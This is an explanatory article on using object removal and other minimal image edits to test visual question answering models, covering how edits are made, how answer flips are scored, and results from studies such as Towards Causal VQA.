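# Object removal and other minimal image edits as adversarial tests of visual reasoning systems

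## What visual question answering is and what counts as an adversarial edit

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Object removal is one way to test VQA systems. A researcher erases one object from a photograph, fills the gap with plausible background (inpainting), and asks the same question before and after the edit. If the object was irrelevant to the question, the answer should stay the same. If the question was about that object, the correct answer usually changes, and the researcher can often state the new one in advance. Models make mistakes in both cases. These mistakes matter because a system can give the right colour or count for reasons that have little to do with the object it was asked about, and an ordinary accuracy test will not show this.

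### How systems answer questions about pictures

In *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues gave the task its present form. They took photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that later removal experiments also use, and asked online workers for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but not a person looking at the picture. The questions include "How many slices of pizza are there?" and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" Ten other people answered each question, and a system's answer gets full marks if at least three of them gave it. About 89% of the answers are a single word.

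Because the answers were so short, early systems could treat the task as classification. Agrawal and colleagues' best system used an image encoder to turn the picture into a list of numbers and a second network to do the same for the question. It multiplied the two lists element by element, and a classifier then chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers. This system reached 57.75% accuracy. The same question network without the picture reached 50.39%, only about seven points lower, since a question like "What color is the banana?" has a likely answer whatever the photograph shows.

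Later designs tried to tie the answer to a place in the image. Attention gives each region a weight that depends on the question. In an example from *Visual question answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a question about the colour of the left of two dogs should put most of the weight on that dog. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) applied the weights to objects and other salient areas instead of regions of a fixed grid. Modular networks build a different network for each question. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the system in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) uses one module to locate red things and another to locate circles, then shifts the circle region upwards and checks whether it overlaps the red region. Even this system mixes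 in a prediction from the question alone, so it can still guess that a bear is brown when the image is poor. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019), which applied automatic object removal to VQA on a large scale, tested a plain classifier, an attention model and a modular network.

Today's systems are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, so no fixed list limits the answers. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement in one line:

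p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

The encoder E cuts the image x into patches and turns each into a vector. The projector P maps those vectors into the space in which the language model f represents words, and f then processes the projected patches and the embedded question q as a single sequence of tokens. Most developers train the encoder and the language model together. Lee and colleagues kept both fixed and trained only the projector, which let GLM-5.2, a text-only language model, take images as input. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic questions with images, the combined model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for guessing. The gap may differ in jointly trained models, but the banana problem clearly persists. Perception also remains a weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failed answers from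 24 multimodal models to visual perception, and the largest single cause, at 21%, was a missed decisive cue.

Some systems also explain their answers. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that answer first and explain afterwards from systems that generate the answer and explanation together. Researchers usually score an explanation by its similarity to a reference explanation that a person wrote for the dataset. This score doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reports the evidence that the answer depended on.

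### Perturbed pixels and edited content

The word "adversarial" comes from work on image classifiers in which the picture hardly changes to the eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an image x that a classifier f labels correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

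Here ‖r‖₂, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. How the changes are chosen matters more than their size. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still identified about half of them correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) call such computed changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

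An adversarial perturbation in this sense is a change to an input that is computed to make the model's output wrong and whose size stays under a numerical bound ε. Besides the ℓ2 norm, researchers measure size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ0 norm, which is the number of pixels that change. Using any of these bounds relies on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

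Erasing a dog from a photograph does not fit this scheme. The edit replaces every pixel of the dog, often by a large amount, and the difference is obvious when the two pictures are compared. The change in content is still small, because only one thing is removed and the rest is meant to remain. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that pixel norms are a poor measure of how much the content changes. In their example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 19, the same distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird in place. They also prove that a distance that always placed pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

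Object removal can count as adversarial under the broad definition that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They separate indistinguishable perturbations, which no human can detect, from content-preserving ones, which may be as visible as the attacker likes provided that, for example, a picture of a particular person is still clearly of that person. Object removal is closest to the content-preserving kind, except that in VQA the question determines which content must be preserved. The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues and of Yeh and colleagues use a fixed rule to pick the object to erase, instead of searching for the removal that does the most damage. Their failure rates are therefore not worst cases, and a low rate would not show that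 a model could withstand an attacker who did search.

### Flips, and when a flip is an error

Write f(I, q) for a model's answer to the question q about the image I, and I∖o for the edited image, from which someone has removed the object o. A flip is a difference between the two answers:

f(I, q) ≠ f(I∖o, q)

This only compares the model's answers with each other. Judging whether a flip is right or wrong also requires the correct answers. Suppose a photograph shows a man reading on a green park bench with a dog asleep at his feet, and an editor erases the dog. For the question "What colour is the bench?", the correct answer is green in both pictures, so the edit is invariant and a flip counts as an error. For the question "How many dogs are there?", the correct answer changes from 1 to 0, so the same edit is covariant and an unchanged answer counts as an error. Whether an edit is invariant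 or covariant therefore depends on the question as well as the edit.

Since each answer is right or wrong, every test has one of four outcomes.

| Before → after | Bench colour (invariant: green, then green) | Number of dogs (covariant: 1, then 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | "green", "green": no flip | "1", "0": flip, as required |
| Right → wrong | "green", "brown": flip | "1", "1": no flip; or "1", "2": flip |
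| Wrong → right | "brown", "green": flip | "0", "0": no flip; or "2", "0": flip |
| Wrong → wrong | "brown", "brown": no flip; or "brown", "red": flip | "2", "2": no flip; or "2", "1": flip |

Under an invariant edit, a change from wrong to right matters as much as a change from right to wrong. It raises the model's accuracy on the edited picture, but the bench is the same, so something about removing the dog changed the answer. Agarwal and colleagues report the two directions separately for this reason. Accuracy on the edited picture can also mislead under a covariant edit, because a model that answers "0" both times is right about the second picture without having detected any difference.

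Researchers do not all use the word "flip" in the same way. For counting questions, Agarwal and colleagues remove one instance of the object being counted and record the prediction as "flipped" unless the second answer is exactly one less than the first. An answer that stays at "1" is therefore recorded as flipped, while a change from "2" to "1" is not, even when both answers are wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues define the same two failures for classifiers, with a norm bound added. A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the model's output but not the correct label, while an invariance-based one changes the correct label but not the output. Confusingly, covariant edits are the ones that expose invariance-based failures. Their experiments on handwritten digits show the risk of testing for only one failure. One classifier was proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of test digits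 under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but some changes within that limit turn one digit into another. On digits altered this way, the classifier agreed with human labels 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% when people had made them by hand. The extreme case in VQA is a model that answers from the question alone, which would pass every invariant test and fail every covariant one.

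### Spurious cues and the judgement of relevance

When an invariant edit changes a model's answer, the usually suspected cause is a spurious cue, a feature that went with the answer in the training data but is not evidence for it in the image at hand. For example, birds and bird feeders often appear in the same photographs. *SpurLens* (2025), a method that ranks such cues by their effect, ranked the feeder as the most influential cue for birds in the vision-language model LLaVA, and gives an example in which a feeder leads the model to report a bird that is not there. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to objects that frequently occur together in training. Object removal can test for this directly. If a model reports a bird in a birdless picture that contains a feeder, a tester can erase the feeder and ask again. The correct answer is "no" both times, so a change from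 "yes" to "no" suggests that the feeder caused the error.

Still, a model is not always wrong to use context. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018), an early study, greyed out one category of object at a time to see how much detectors relied on it. It observes that an object's own pixels are often ambiguous and that neighbouring objects can help to identify it. If leaves hide most of a small shape beside a feeder, the feeder is a fair reason to guess "bird", though the same object can be a spurious cue in another photograph.

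Relevance to the question is also hard to define. If the question about the park photograph is "Is the man alone?", people may disagree about whether removing the dog changes the answer, even though the question doesn't mention a dog. An experiment with thousands of pictures needs a rule for deciding relevance, and the rules differ. Agarwal and colleagues treat an object as removable if neither the question nor the answer mentions it, on the stated assumption that unmentioned objects are irrelevant. This rule allows the dog to be removed. Yeh and colleagues also keep whatever the question and answer mention, but they choose the object to remove from those named in the reference explanation. If that explanation is "because a dog is lying at his feet", the dog becomes a candidate because a person cited it as evidence. A flip after that removal might be a sensible response, since the evidence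 is no longer in the picture. A flip rate therefore means little without the rule used to decide which objects were irrelevant.

Content edits were used earlier to test object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and name them. Where the VQA experiments remove objects, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) added them in *The Elephant in the Room*. They pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it about. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair instead. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and labelled a real chair a couch. Sliding the object across the picture was enough to cause these errors, with no optimisation and no norm limiting the size of the change. Across 29 images, 20.6% of positions disturbed the detection of at least one original object, under a fairly loose standard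 for matching the boxes before and after. The figure fell to 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the original ones, so much of the effect came from obstruction, but some occurred without any overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues also suspected that the abrupt edges of the pasted objects contributed, since they may resemble nothing in the training images. The patch that replaces an erased object may cause the same problem.

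## How an object is removed while the rest of the image is kept

To erase the dog from the park photograph, a researcher must decide which pixels belong to the dog, inpaint them, and stop everything else from changing. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, describe the usual pipeline. A detector finds the object that a text prompt names, a segmentation model outlines it, and an inpainting model fills the outlined region. To protect the rest, the software can then paste the filling into the original photograph:

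I∖o = M ⊙ F + (1 − M) ⊙ I

Here F is the picture the inpainting model produces, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M is 1 at every pixel the edit may replace and 0 elsewhere, so the edited image keeps the original value exactly wherever M is 0. An edit can go wrong if M misses part of the dog, F contains something other than background, or the software skips the pasting and returns a whole new picture.

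### Choosing the object and drawing its mask

MS COCO supplies outlines for 80 categories of object, but questions often use other words for them. For example, "lady" and "biker" both refer to objects that COCO labels "person". Agarwal and colleagues therefore compiled a broad list that links such words to categories, so that "food", "fruit" and even "eating" all protect donuts from removal. Yeh and colleagues built a similar list, and they erase the most frequent object when several qualify. If a list lacks a synonym, the program may erase the object that the question is about.

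Agarwal and colleagues found that their inpainter left images heavily distorted when the object was large, so they erase a category only if its largest instance covers less than 10% of the image. For invariant edits, they erase every instance of the category, so the total erased area can exceed 10%. For example, if five people each cover a separate 6% of an image, removing them all erases 30% of it.

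They also need to leave the object in question intact, and measure the risk with an overlap score:

overlap = |M_target ∩ M_question| / |M_question|

M_target is the enlarged mask of the object to erase, M_question is the enlarged mask of whatever the question and answer mention, and the bars count pixels. The object can be erased only if the score is below 10%. Because the overlap is divided by the size of M_question, the limit is stricter when the question is about something small. If a dog's mask shares 300 pixels with a bench of 20,000 pixels, the score is 1.5% and the dog can be erased, but the same overlap with a book of 1,000 pixels gives a score of 30%, so the dog stays. For counting questions, Agarwal and colleagues allow no overlap, since erasing one of two sheep must leave the other whole.

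*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PURGE, a framework that uses edited images to train models not to rely on spurious cues, and its filters are tighter. The object must cover between 1.5% and 20% of the image, and its bounding box may overlap the box of any other annotated object by at most 0.08 (the shared area divided by the combined area). PURGE also excludes photographs with more than ten annotated objects, objects close to the border, and very ragged or spindly masks. These filters select easy scenes, in which a fairly prominent object stands apart from its neighbours, so a model that handles such edits might still fail on an image of a crowded street.

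Removing an object cleanly requires an accurate outline of it. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) found that COCO's polygon outlines often fail to cover the whole object when they built *BEAF*, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present before and after its removal. They kept only COCO's bounding boxes and used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model, to trace the object inside each box. They then enlarged each mask slightly, as most such pipelines do. Otherwise, removing a dog might leave a thin rim of brown fur around the gap, which would be a clue to the dog and which the inpainting model might extend inwards.

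Systems enlarge the mask by very different amounts. PURGE passes a 13×13 elliptical kernel over the mask, which extends it by about six pixels in each direction. The editing system in *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) enlarges masks by 100 pixels to leave room for changes in the edited object's size and shape. That margin is useful for enlarging a hat in a portrait, but it is far too large for a test of visual reasoning, because the band around the object may contain what the question asks about.

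### Filling the gap

Agarwal and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to fill the gap and a second learns to tell the results from real photographs. Moon and colleagues used LaMa, as did PURGE. LaMa is an inpainting network whose layers can draw on distant parts of the picture as well as the area around the gap. Yeh and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over many small steps.

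Diffusion models are more powerful generators than LaMa, but this can be a drawback, and Moon and colleagues found LaMa better at removal. In *OSOR*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point to a likely reason, which is that developers optimise general inpainting models to complete pictures rather than to remove objects. If a dog is cut out at a man's feet but its leash still leads into the gap, a model trained on ordinary photographs may well put another dog there. An added object can spoil a test without anyone noticing. For example, if the filled area contains a cat and the question is "How many animals are there?", a model being tested that correctly answers "1" will be marked wrong by the answer key.

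PURGE gives LaMa only a square crop around the object, with 40% padding and sides of 224 to 640 pixels, and pastes the result back into the image. Pixels outside the crop stay exactly the same. Pixels inside the crop but outside the mask may change, particularly when the software has to resize the crop before pasting it.

### Keeping the other pixels

Many current editing models need no mask. The user types "remove the dog" and the model returns a complete new picture, in which anything may have changed. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one edit that also beautified a person and another that also moved an elephant.

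Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, measured the problem on 1,053 edits of various kinds, each with a human-drawn mask, using the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit. They compared the pixels outside the mask before and after by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values between 0 and 1, this is

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(e)

where e is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. A single call to the model gave 12.1 decibels at a resolution of 512×512, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.25, or 63 of the 255 brightness levels, in the part of the picture that nobody had asked to alter. At 1024×1024, which suits the model better, a subset of 160 edits gave 22.3 decibels, or about 20 levels. PSNR punishes small shifts in position heavily, so some of this may be displacement and not repainting. Even so, these are not pictures that differ by one object.

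Pasting only the masked region of the output back into the original image prevents changes outside the mask. Jiang and colleagues report that the pixels outside the mask then matched the original exactly, and that similarity to a human-made version of the edit, measured with the image encoder DINO, rose from 0.67 to 0.85. However, an inaccurate mask can leave content that should be kept unprotected. When a program drew the masks and a face or printed text was nearby, masked editing still altered that face or text in 48% of cases. Their controller checks such content separately and shrinks the editable region when it detects damage, which cut this to 2%. Only 53% of the edits succeeded under these constraints, so a researcher who wants clean images this way should expect to discard many.

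Editing can also change an image's resolution. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from each of 452 photographs. They used the generative editor Nano Banana 2 for 64% of the edits and a manual eraser for the rest. The generative editor returns images at its own resolution, so a 450×450 original can come back at 1024×1024. Luo and colleagues prepared all images the same way, but they only capped the longest side at 1,600 pixels, which doesn't remove this difference. The edited image may therefore differ from the original in size and overall sharpness as well as in the missing part.

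### Shadows, leashes and footprints

Even a mask that outlines an object perfectly leaves out its shadow, which can remain in the image after the object is removed. Moon and colleagues found this problem with masks from both SAM and COCO. They also found leftover fragments of objects. A cat's tail left in the image, for example, strongly hints that a cat was there. They had human annotators sort the automatic results and repair the inadequate ones by hand, which produced 1,727 edited images from 500 originals.

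Removal tools of 2026 try to do this automatically. Zhou and colleagues trained their model, OSOR, on 280,000 pairs of pictures with and without an object. For part of the training, they deliberately used masks that covered the object but missed its shadow or reflection. Besides filling the region, the model predicts a soft map with a value between 0 and 1 at each location. The software uses this map instead of the hard mask to blend the filling into the photograph, so the erased region can expand to include a shadow the user didn't mark. OSOR runs in a single diffusion step and takes under a second for a 1024×1024 image on one data-centre graphics processor.

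Huang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning*, go further than shadows. They list four kinds of leftover evidence:

- effects of light, such as shadows and reflections
- things physically attached to the object, such as a dog's leash
- traces that it made, such as footprints in sand
- things that lose their purpose without it, such as the sign for a charging station that has gone

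Their system uses GPT-4o to list what else would look wrong if the object were absent, then segments every item on the list and erases them together. GPT-4o also describes the expected scene and compares the edited image with that description. A second round of removal can then erase remnants or invented content.

This improves photo editing but creates a dilemma for VQA. If the dog's shadow stays, a model that still reports a dog may be making a fair inference from the shadow. If the leash is removed too, the correct answer to "What is the man holding?" changes. A researcher who uses such a tool has to check every erased item against the question, but the rules from Agarwal and colleagues and from Yeh and colleagues cover only the object targeted for removal. OSOR's soft map also lets pixels outside the supplied mask change, so the mask no longer records the full edit, and the researcher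 has to compare the original and edited images to find the altered region.

### Checking the edited picture

Agarwal and colleagues showed about 4,960 edited images to three people each, with the question and the original answer, and asked whether the answer was still correct. All three said yes in 91% of cases. This checks whether the answers still hold, which matters most for an invariant test, but it doesn't check whether the images look realistic, because people can accept an answer even when the picture looks obviously doctored.

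Luo and colleagues showed three annotators all the original and edited images in shuffled order, without telling them which were which. The annotators answered the same question as the models and rated visible traces of editing from 1 to 5. The team redid an edit if at least two annotators still saw the part, at least two rated the traces 4 or higher, or at least two could not find the part in the original. This happened to 21 of the 452 items. In the final set, the average rating for traces of editing was 2.8 for the edited images and 1.4 for the originals, so the procedure removed the worst edits but people could still see a difference.

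Automatic checks take less work but detect fewer kinds of fault. PURGE measures the average colour change in a ring around the edge of the mask and discards the image if that average exceeds 45. This catches a visible seam but would miss a new object in the middle of the filled area. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (EDCT; Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) uses instruction-driven editors and does not paste the result through a mask, so it has to test where the picture changed. It segments the target with SAM 2, enlarges the mask, then aligns the original and edited pictures to cancel small shifts. It marks a pixel as changed if its colour, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. EDCT retries a failed edit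 once, which fixes about a fifth of the failures.

Both limits are lenient. An editor could repaint a fifth of the dog and still pass. Ding and colleagues compared the check with human judgement on 128 edits, and it agreed with one annotator 89.8% of the time and with the other 95.3%. But the annotators accepted at least 100 and 112 of these edits, so a check that passed every edit would have agreed with them at least 78% and 88% of the time. The comparison gives the check moderate support, since most of the agreement is explained by the editing models producing edits that people usually accepted.

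| Source | Limits on the object | Mask and filling | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Largest instance under 10% of the image; overlap under 10%, or zero for counting | Enlarged COCO outlines; adversarial network | Three people judge a sample of the answers |
| Moon and colleagues | No numerical limit; people reject poor results | Enlarged SAM masks; LaMa | People sort all results and repair some by hand |
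| PURGE | 1.5–20% of the image; box overlap at most 0.08 | COCO outlines with a 13×13 enlargement; LaMa on a local crop | Colour change around the edge at most 45 |
| Ding and colleagues | None on size | Editing model without a mask | Over 10% changed inside, under 30% outside |
| Luo and colleagues | One visible, unobstructed part, chosen by hand | Generative editor or manual eraser | Three blind annotators; scores for traces of editing |

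### Minimal in pixels

Researchers who call an edit "minimal" may mean that it changes few pixels, that it hardly changes the overall meaning of the picture, or that it removes as few objects as possible. An edit can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

Different removal procedures change very different numbers of pixels in, for example, a 640×480 photograph (307,200 pixels) with an object near the middle that fills a 60×80 rectangle.

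| Region that may change | Pixels | Share of image |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | 4,800 | 1.6% |
| Mask enlarged by 6 pixels a side (72×92) | 6,624 | 2.2% |
| PURGE's smallest crop (224×224) | 50,176 | 16.3% |
| Mask enlarged by 100 pixels a side (260×280) | 72,800 | 23.7% |
| Outside pixels that may change under EDCT's 30% limit | 90,172 | 29.4% |
| Pixel-level perturbation of 4/255 everywhere | 307,200 | 100% |

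EDCT's limit lets the editor change up to 30% of the 300,576 pixels outside the mask, an area more than 13 times that of the mask. Good editors may stay well below this limit, but an image that reached it would be weak evidence that one object caused a flip. Changes too faint for the program to mark do not count towards the limit.

The last row shows why counting changed pixels is not enough to decide which edit is smaller. Removal changes 2.2% of the pixels and the perturbation changes all of them, so removal is far smaller by the ℓ0 norm. The order reverses under the ℓ∞ norm, because the perturbation changes each value by at most 4 levels, while a removal can turn black into white. Under the ℓ2 norm, the order depends on the colours. With three colour values per pixel, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of √921,600 × 4/255, or about 15. The removal reaches the same size if the values inside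 its mask change by a root mean square of about 27 levels, and replacing a brown dog with green grass will usually exceed that.

### Minimal in meaning

Yeh and colleagues set no limit on the size of the erased object. To support their description of the edits as "minimal and localized", they report the cosine similarity between CLIP vectors of the original and edited images. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and it turns each picture into a vector, or list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1, or 100%, when they point in the same direction. It averaged 81.7% on the VQA-X dataset and 82.1% on A-OKVQA.

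Two unrelated photographs typically have a CLIP similarity of around 0.5, depending on the version of the model, because CLIP places all photographs in a fairly narrow range of directions. A score of 0.82 therefore does not mean that 82% of the content remains. Yeh and colleagues give no baseline for their images, but if it were 0.5, a score of 0.82 would lie about two thirds of the way from an unrelated picture to an identical one. Moon and colleagues' data show a similarly high baseline when CLIP compares pictures with words. After they erased an object, the match between that region and the object's name fell only from 53.7 to 47.9.

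In Jiang and colleagues' data, original photographs scored 0.930 against their human-edited versions, while pictures that Qwen-Image-Edit had entirely re-rendered scored 0.820 against the same versions. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different versions of CLIP, but 82% looks more like a substantial change than a minimal one. That would not be surprising, since one of the published examples erases the people from a photograph of a ski slope. The score also does not show that the edits are "localized", because CLIP gives one vector for the whole picture, with no indication of where the change happened.

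### Minimal in the number of objects

Instead of picking the object by a fixed rule, a researcher could look for the smallest set of objects S whose removal changes the answer:

minimise |S| subject to f(I∖S, q) ≠ f(I, q)

Finding the smallest set of objects whose removal changes the model's answer resembles the search for the smallest perturbation that Szegedy and colleagues set up for classifiers, but with whole objects in place of pixel values. A picture with six removable objects has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible sets. An exhaustive search tries single objects, then pairs, then triples, and so on, and stops when the answer first changes, which guarantees that no smaller set would have worked. Each trial needs its own inpainting and its own call to the model, and the number of sets roughly doubles with each additional object, reaching 1,023 for ten objects.

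A greedy search requires fewer trials. It erases each object separately, keeps the removal that most reduces the model's confidence in its original answer, and repeats this with the remaining objects. This takes at most 21 trials for six objects (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) and 55 for ten. The search needs access to the model's confidence because the answer alone can't be used to rank removals that leave it unchanged.

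Greedy search can also miss the smallest set of objects whose removal changes the answer. Suppose a model answers "kitchen" as long as it detects a kettle or a toaster. Erasing either one alone has no effect, while erasing the clock, the plant, the cup or the book lowers the model's confidence a little each time. Greedy search erases those four first, so the answer changes only when all six objects are gone, after 21 trials. Testing all 6 single objects and then all 15 pairs would have found the kettle and toaster in at most 21 trials. Greedy search's result can be improved by putting the objects back one at a time and erasing again only those whose return restores the original answer. The remaining set has no unnecessary objects, though a different set may be smaller.

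Combining the masks and inpainting the original once is safer than editing an already edited picture, whichever search method is used. When Jiang and colleagues fed Qwen-Image-Edit its own output without a mask, PSNR outside the intended region fell from 12.1 to 9.9 decibels. Removing the fewest objects does not necessarily change the fewest pixels, since one sofa may cover more of the picture than all the cups on the table.

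### Letting a network find the smallest edit

*COIN* (Boukhers, Hartmann and Jürjens, 2022) trains a network to make the edit without a list of objects. It uses questions about colour and shape and a VQA model called MUTAN. For each question, Grad-CAM produces a map M, with values between 0 and 1, of how much each part of the picture affected MUTAN's answer. The network receives the picture, the map, the question and the answer, and generates a new picture, which is blended into the original in proportion to M. Training rewards the network for moving MUTAN away from its original answer and penalises it for changing the picture, most heavily where M is low. A second network penalises pictures that look unreal.

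Of 12,096 generated images, 37.82% changed MUTAN's answer. The rate was 38.05% for questions about colour and 25.45% for questions about shape. In a survey, 94 participants judged that the edit fell on the object in question in 50.1% of samples. In 32.2% it fell elsewhere, spilled over, or covered only a small part of the region of interest, and in the rest they could not tell. Much of this follows from the design, since the map shows where MUTAN attended, which was sometimes the wrong place.

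The average change was 0.0175. If this is a mean per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, as its size suggests, it equals about 4.5 of 255 levels, almost the same as the perturbation in the worked example. Edits that changed the answer were no larger than edits that failed to (0.0173 against 0.0177), so the size of an edit hardly predicts its effect. For shape questions, Boukhers and colleagues describe barely noticeable edits that changed MUTAN's answer but left the shape roughly as it was. A network that learns to change an answer by altering the image as little as possible can drift towards the invisible perturbations studied in classifier research. Participants also judged the new answer correct for only 40.5% of the generated images, and because nobody fixes the correct answer in advance, a changed answer under COIN is not by itself an error. Removing a named object is a cruder edit,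 but the researcher can say beforehand what will be gone and what the answer should then be.

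## Removing objects the question does not mention

The group that brought object removal to VQA first tried it on image classifiers. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time from COCO photographs and compared a classifier's scores for the edited pictures. The score for "keyboard" should be higher for every picture that still contains the keyboard than for the one without it. Averaged over all classes, this failed in 34% of cases, because the picture without the object scored higher than at least one picture that kept the object but lacked one of its neighbours. The classifier often missed a keyboard when there was no monitor nearby.

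Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to visual question answering (VQA) in *Towards Causal VQA*, posted in December 2019 and published in 2020 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The three models they tested are now obsolete, but the test and the difficulties in interpreting it are still relevant.

### Building the test items

The images and questions come from the validation split of VQA v2, and the models were trained only on the training split. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced VQA v2 as a larger and better balanced successor to the dataset of Agrawal and colleagues.

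Agarwal and colleagues kept a question only if all ten people who answered it had given the same answer, because an ambiguous question might have made a model look unstable. This filter also favors yes/no questions. Gurari and Grauman (2016) found in *Visual Question* that, in the first VQA dataset, all ten people agreed on 54% of yes/no questions, 35% of questions with a number as the answer and 22% of the rest. Yes/no questions made up 38% of that dataset, and keeping only the questions with unanimous answers raises that share to about 57%.

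For each remaining question, a program matched the words of the question and the answer to COCO's 80 object classes and erased a class that neither mentioned, within the limits on size and overlap. Each edited version kept the original answer as the correct one. A photograph with several removable classes gave several edited versions, each with a different class removed. About 45,000 questions had something removable, and they yielded 108,239 edited test items, or 2.4 per question. Agarwal and colleagues call the dataset IV-VQA, for "invariant VQA". Its flip rates are calculated per item, so questions about photographs with more removable classes count more heavily.

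### How often the answers changed

The plain classifier CNN+LSTM changed its answer on 17.9% of the items, compared with 7.9% for the attention model SAAA ("Show, Ask, Attend and Answer") and 6.5% for the modular network SNMN.

*Supplementary- Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2020), a supplement to the paper, gives the direction of the flips for all three models on a stricter subset, in which the masks of the erased object and the object the question mentions do not overlap.

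| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original VQA v2 questions | 60.2% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Flips, all edited items | 17.9% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Flips, items with no overlap | 17.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| of which right → wrong | 7.3% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| of which wrong → right | 6.8% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| of which wrong → wrong | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Flips are almost as common in the stricter subset, so few of them can be due to the mask's edge damaging the object the question asks about. Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right also nearly cancel. CNN+LSTM changed its answer on more than one item in six, but its accuracy on these items fell by only about half a point (7.3 − 6.8). Accuracy fell by 0.7 points for SAAA and 0.3 for SNMN. Judged by accuracy alone, removing irrelevant objects would seem to have had almost no effect.

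Agarwal and colleagues point out that SAAA was the most accurate model but SNMN was the most stable. This holds for the models as originally trained, but the stability ranking reversed when they retrained SNMN at a lower learning rate, and it flipped on 8.1% of items against SAAA's 7.5%. They also fine-tuned both models on unedited pictures for five kinds of question, and SNMN then flipped slightly more often than SAAA in all five. The two models therefore differ in stability about as much as two training runs of one of them, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether modular networks are more stable than attention-based ones. The gap between either model and CNN+LSTM is much larger and remains after retraining.

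The flip rate depended more on the kind of question. In those fine-tuned versions, SAAA's answers flipped on 6% of questions beginning "is this a", 7% of those beginning "what color is the", and 13% of those beginning "how many", although the program had erased none of the objects to be counted.

Newer models did no better. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, ran the same test on UNITER, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of images with text before any training on VQA questions. Its answers flipped on 8.5% of items in the smaller version and 8.2% in the larger one. Variants with adversarial training flipped on about 7%, still above SNMN's 6.5%.

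### What the flips look like

In one published example, the question is "What room of a house is this?" and the correct answer is "kitchen". SAAA answered "bathroom" for the original image and "kitchen" after the program erased a bowl. SAAA may have mistaken the bowl for a washbasin, but nothing confirms this. Agarwal and colleagues found that SAAA's attention maps for both versions were diffuse, with no one object standing out.

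The cue is clearer in another example. A photograph includes a toilet, and the question asks what the room to the right is called. The correct answer is again "kitchen". All three models said "bathroom", and when the toilet was removed, all three said "living room". Both answers were wrong, so the change would not affect an accuracy score, but the toilet evidently had a strong influence on the first answer.

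Similarly, on a question about colour, erasing a pink umbrella changed the colour that models gave for a different object, as if they had been reading the colour from the wrong object. Other flips on colour questions had no such pattern. When a person was removed from a picture with an orange cone, two models' answers about the cone's colour became correct, with CNN+LSTM changing from "brown" to "orange" and SNMN from "white" to "orange", but SAAA changed from "orange" to "white".

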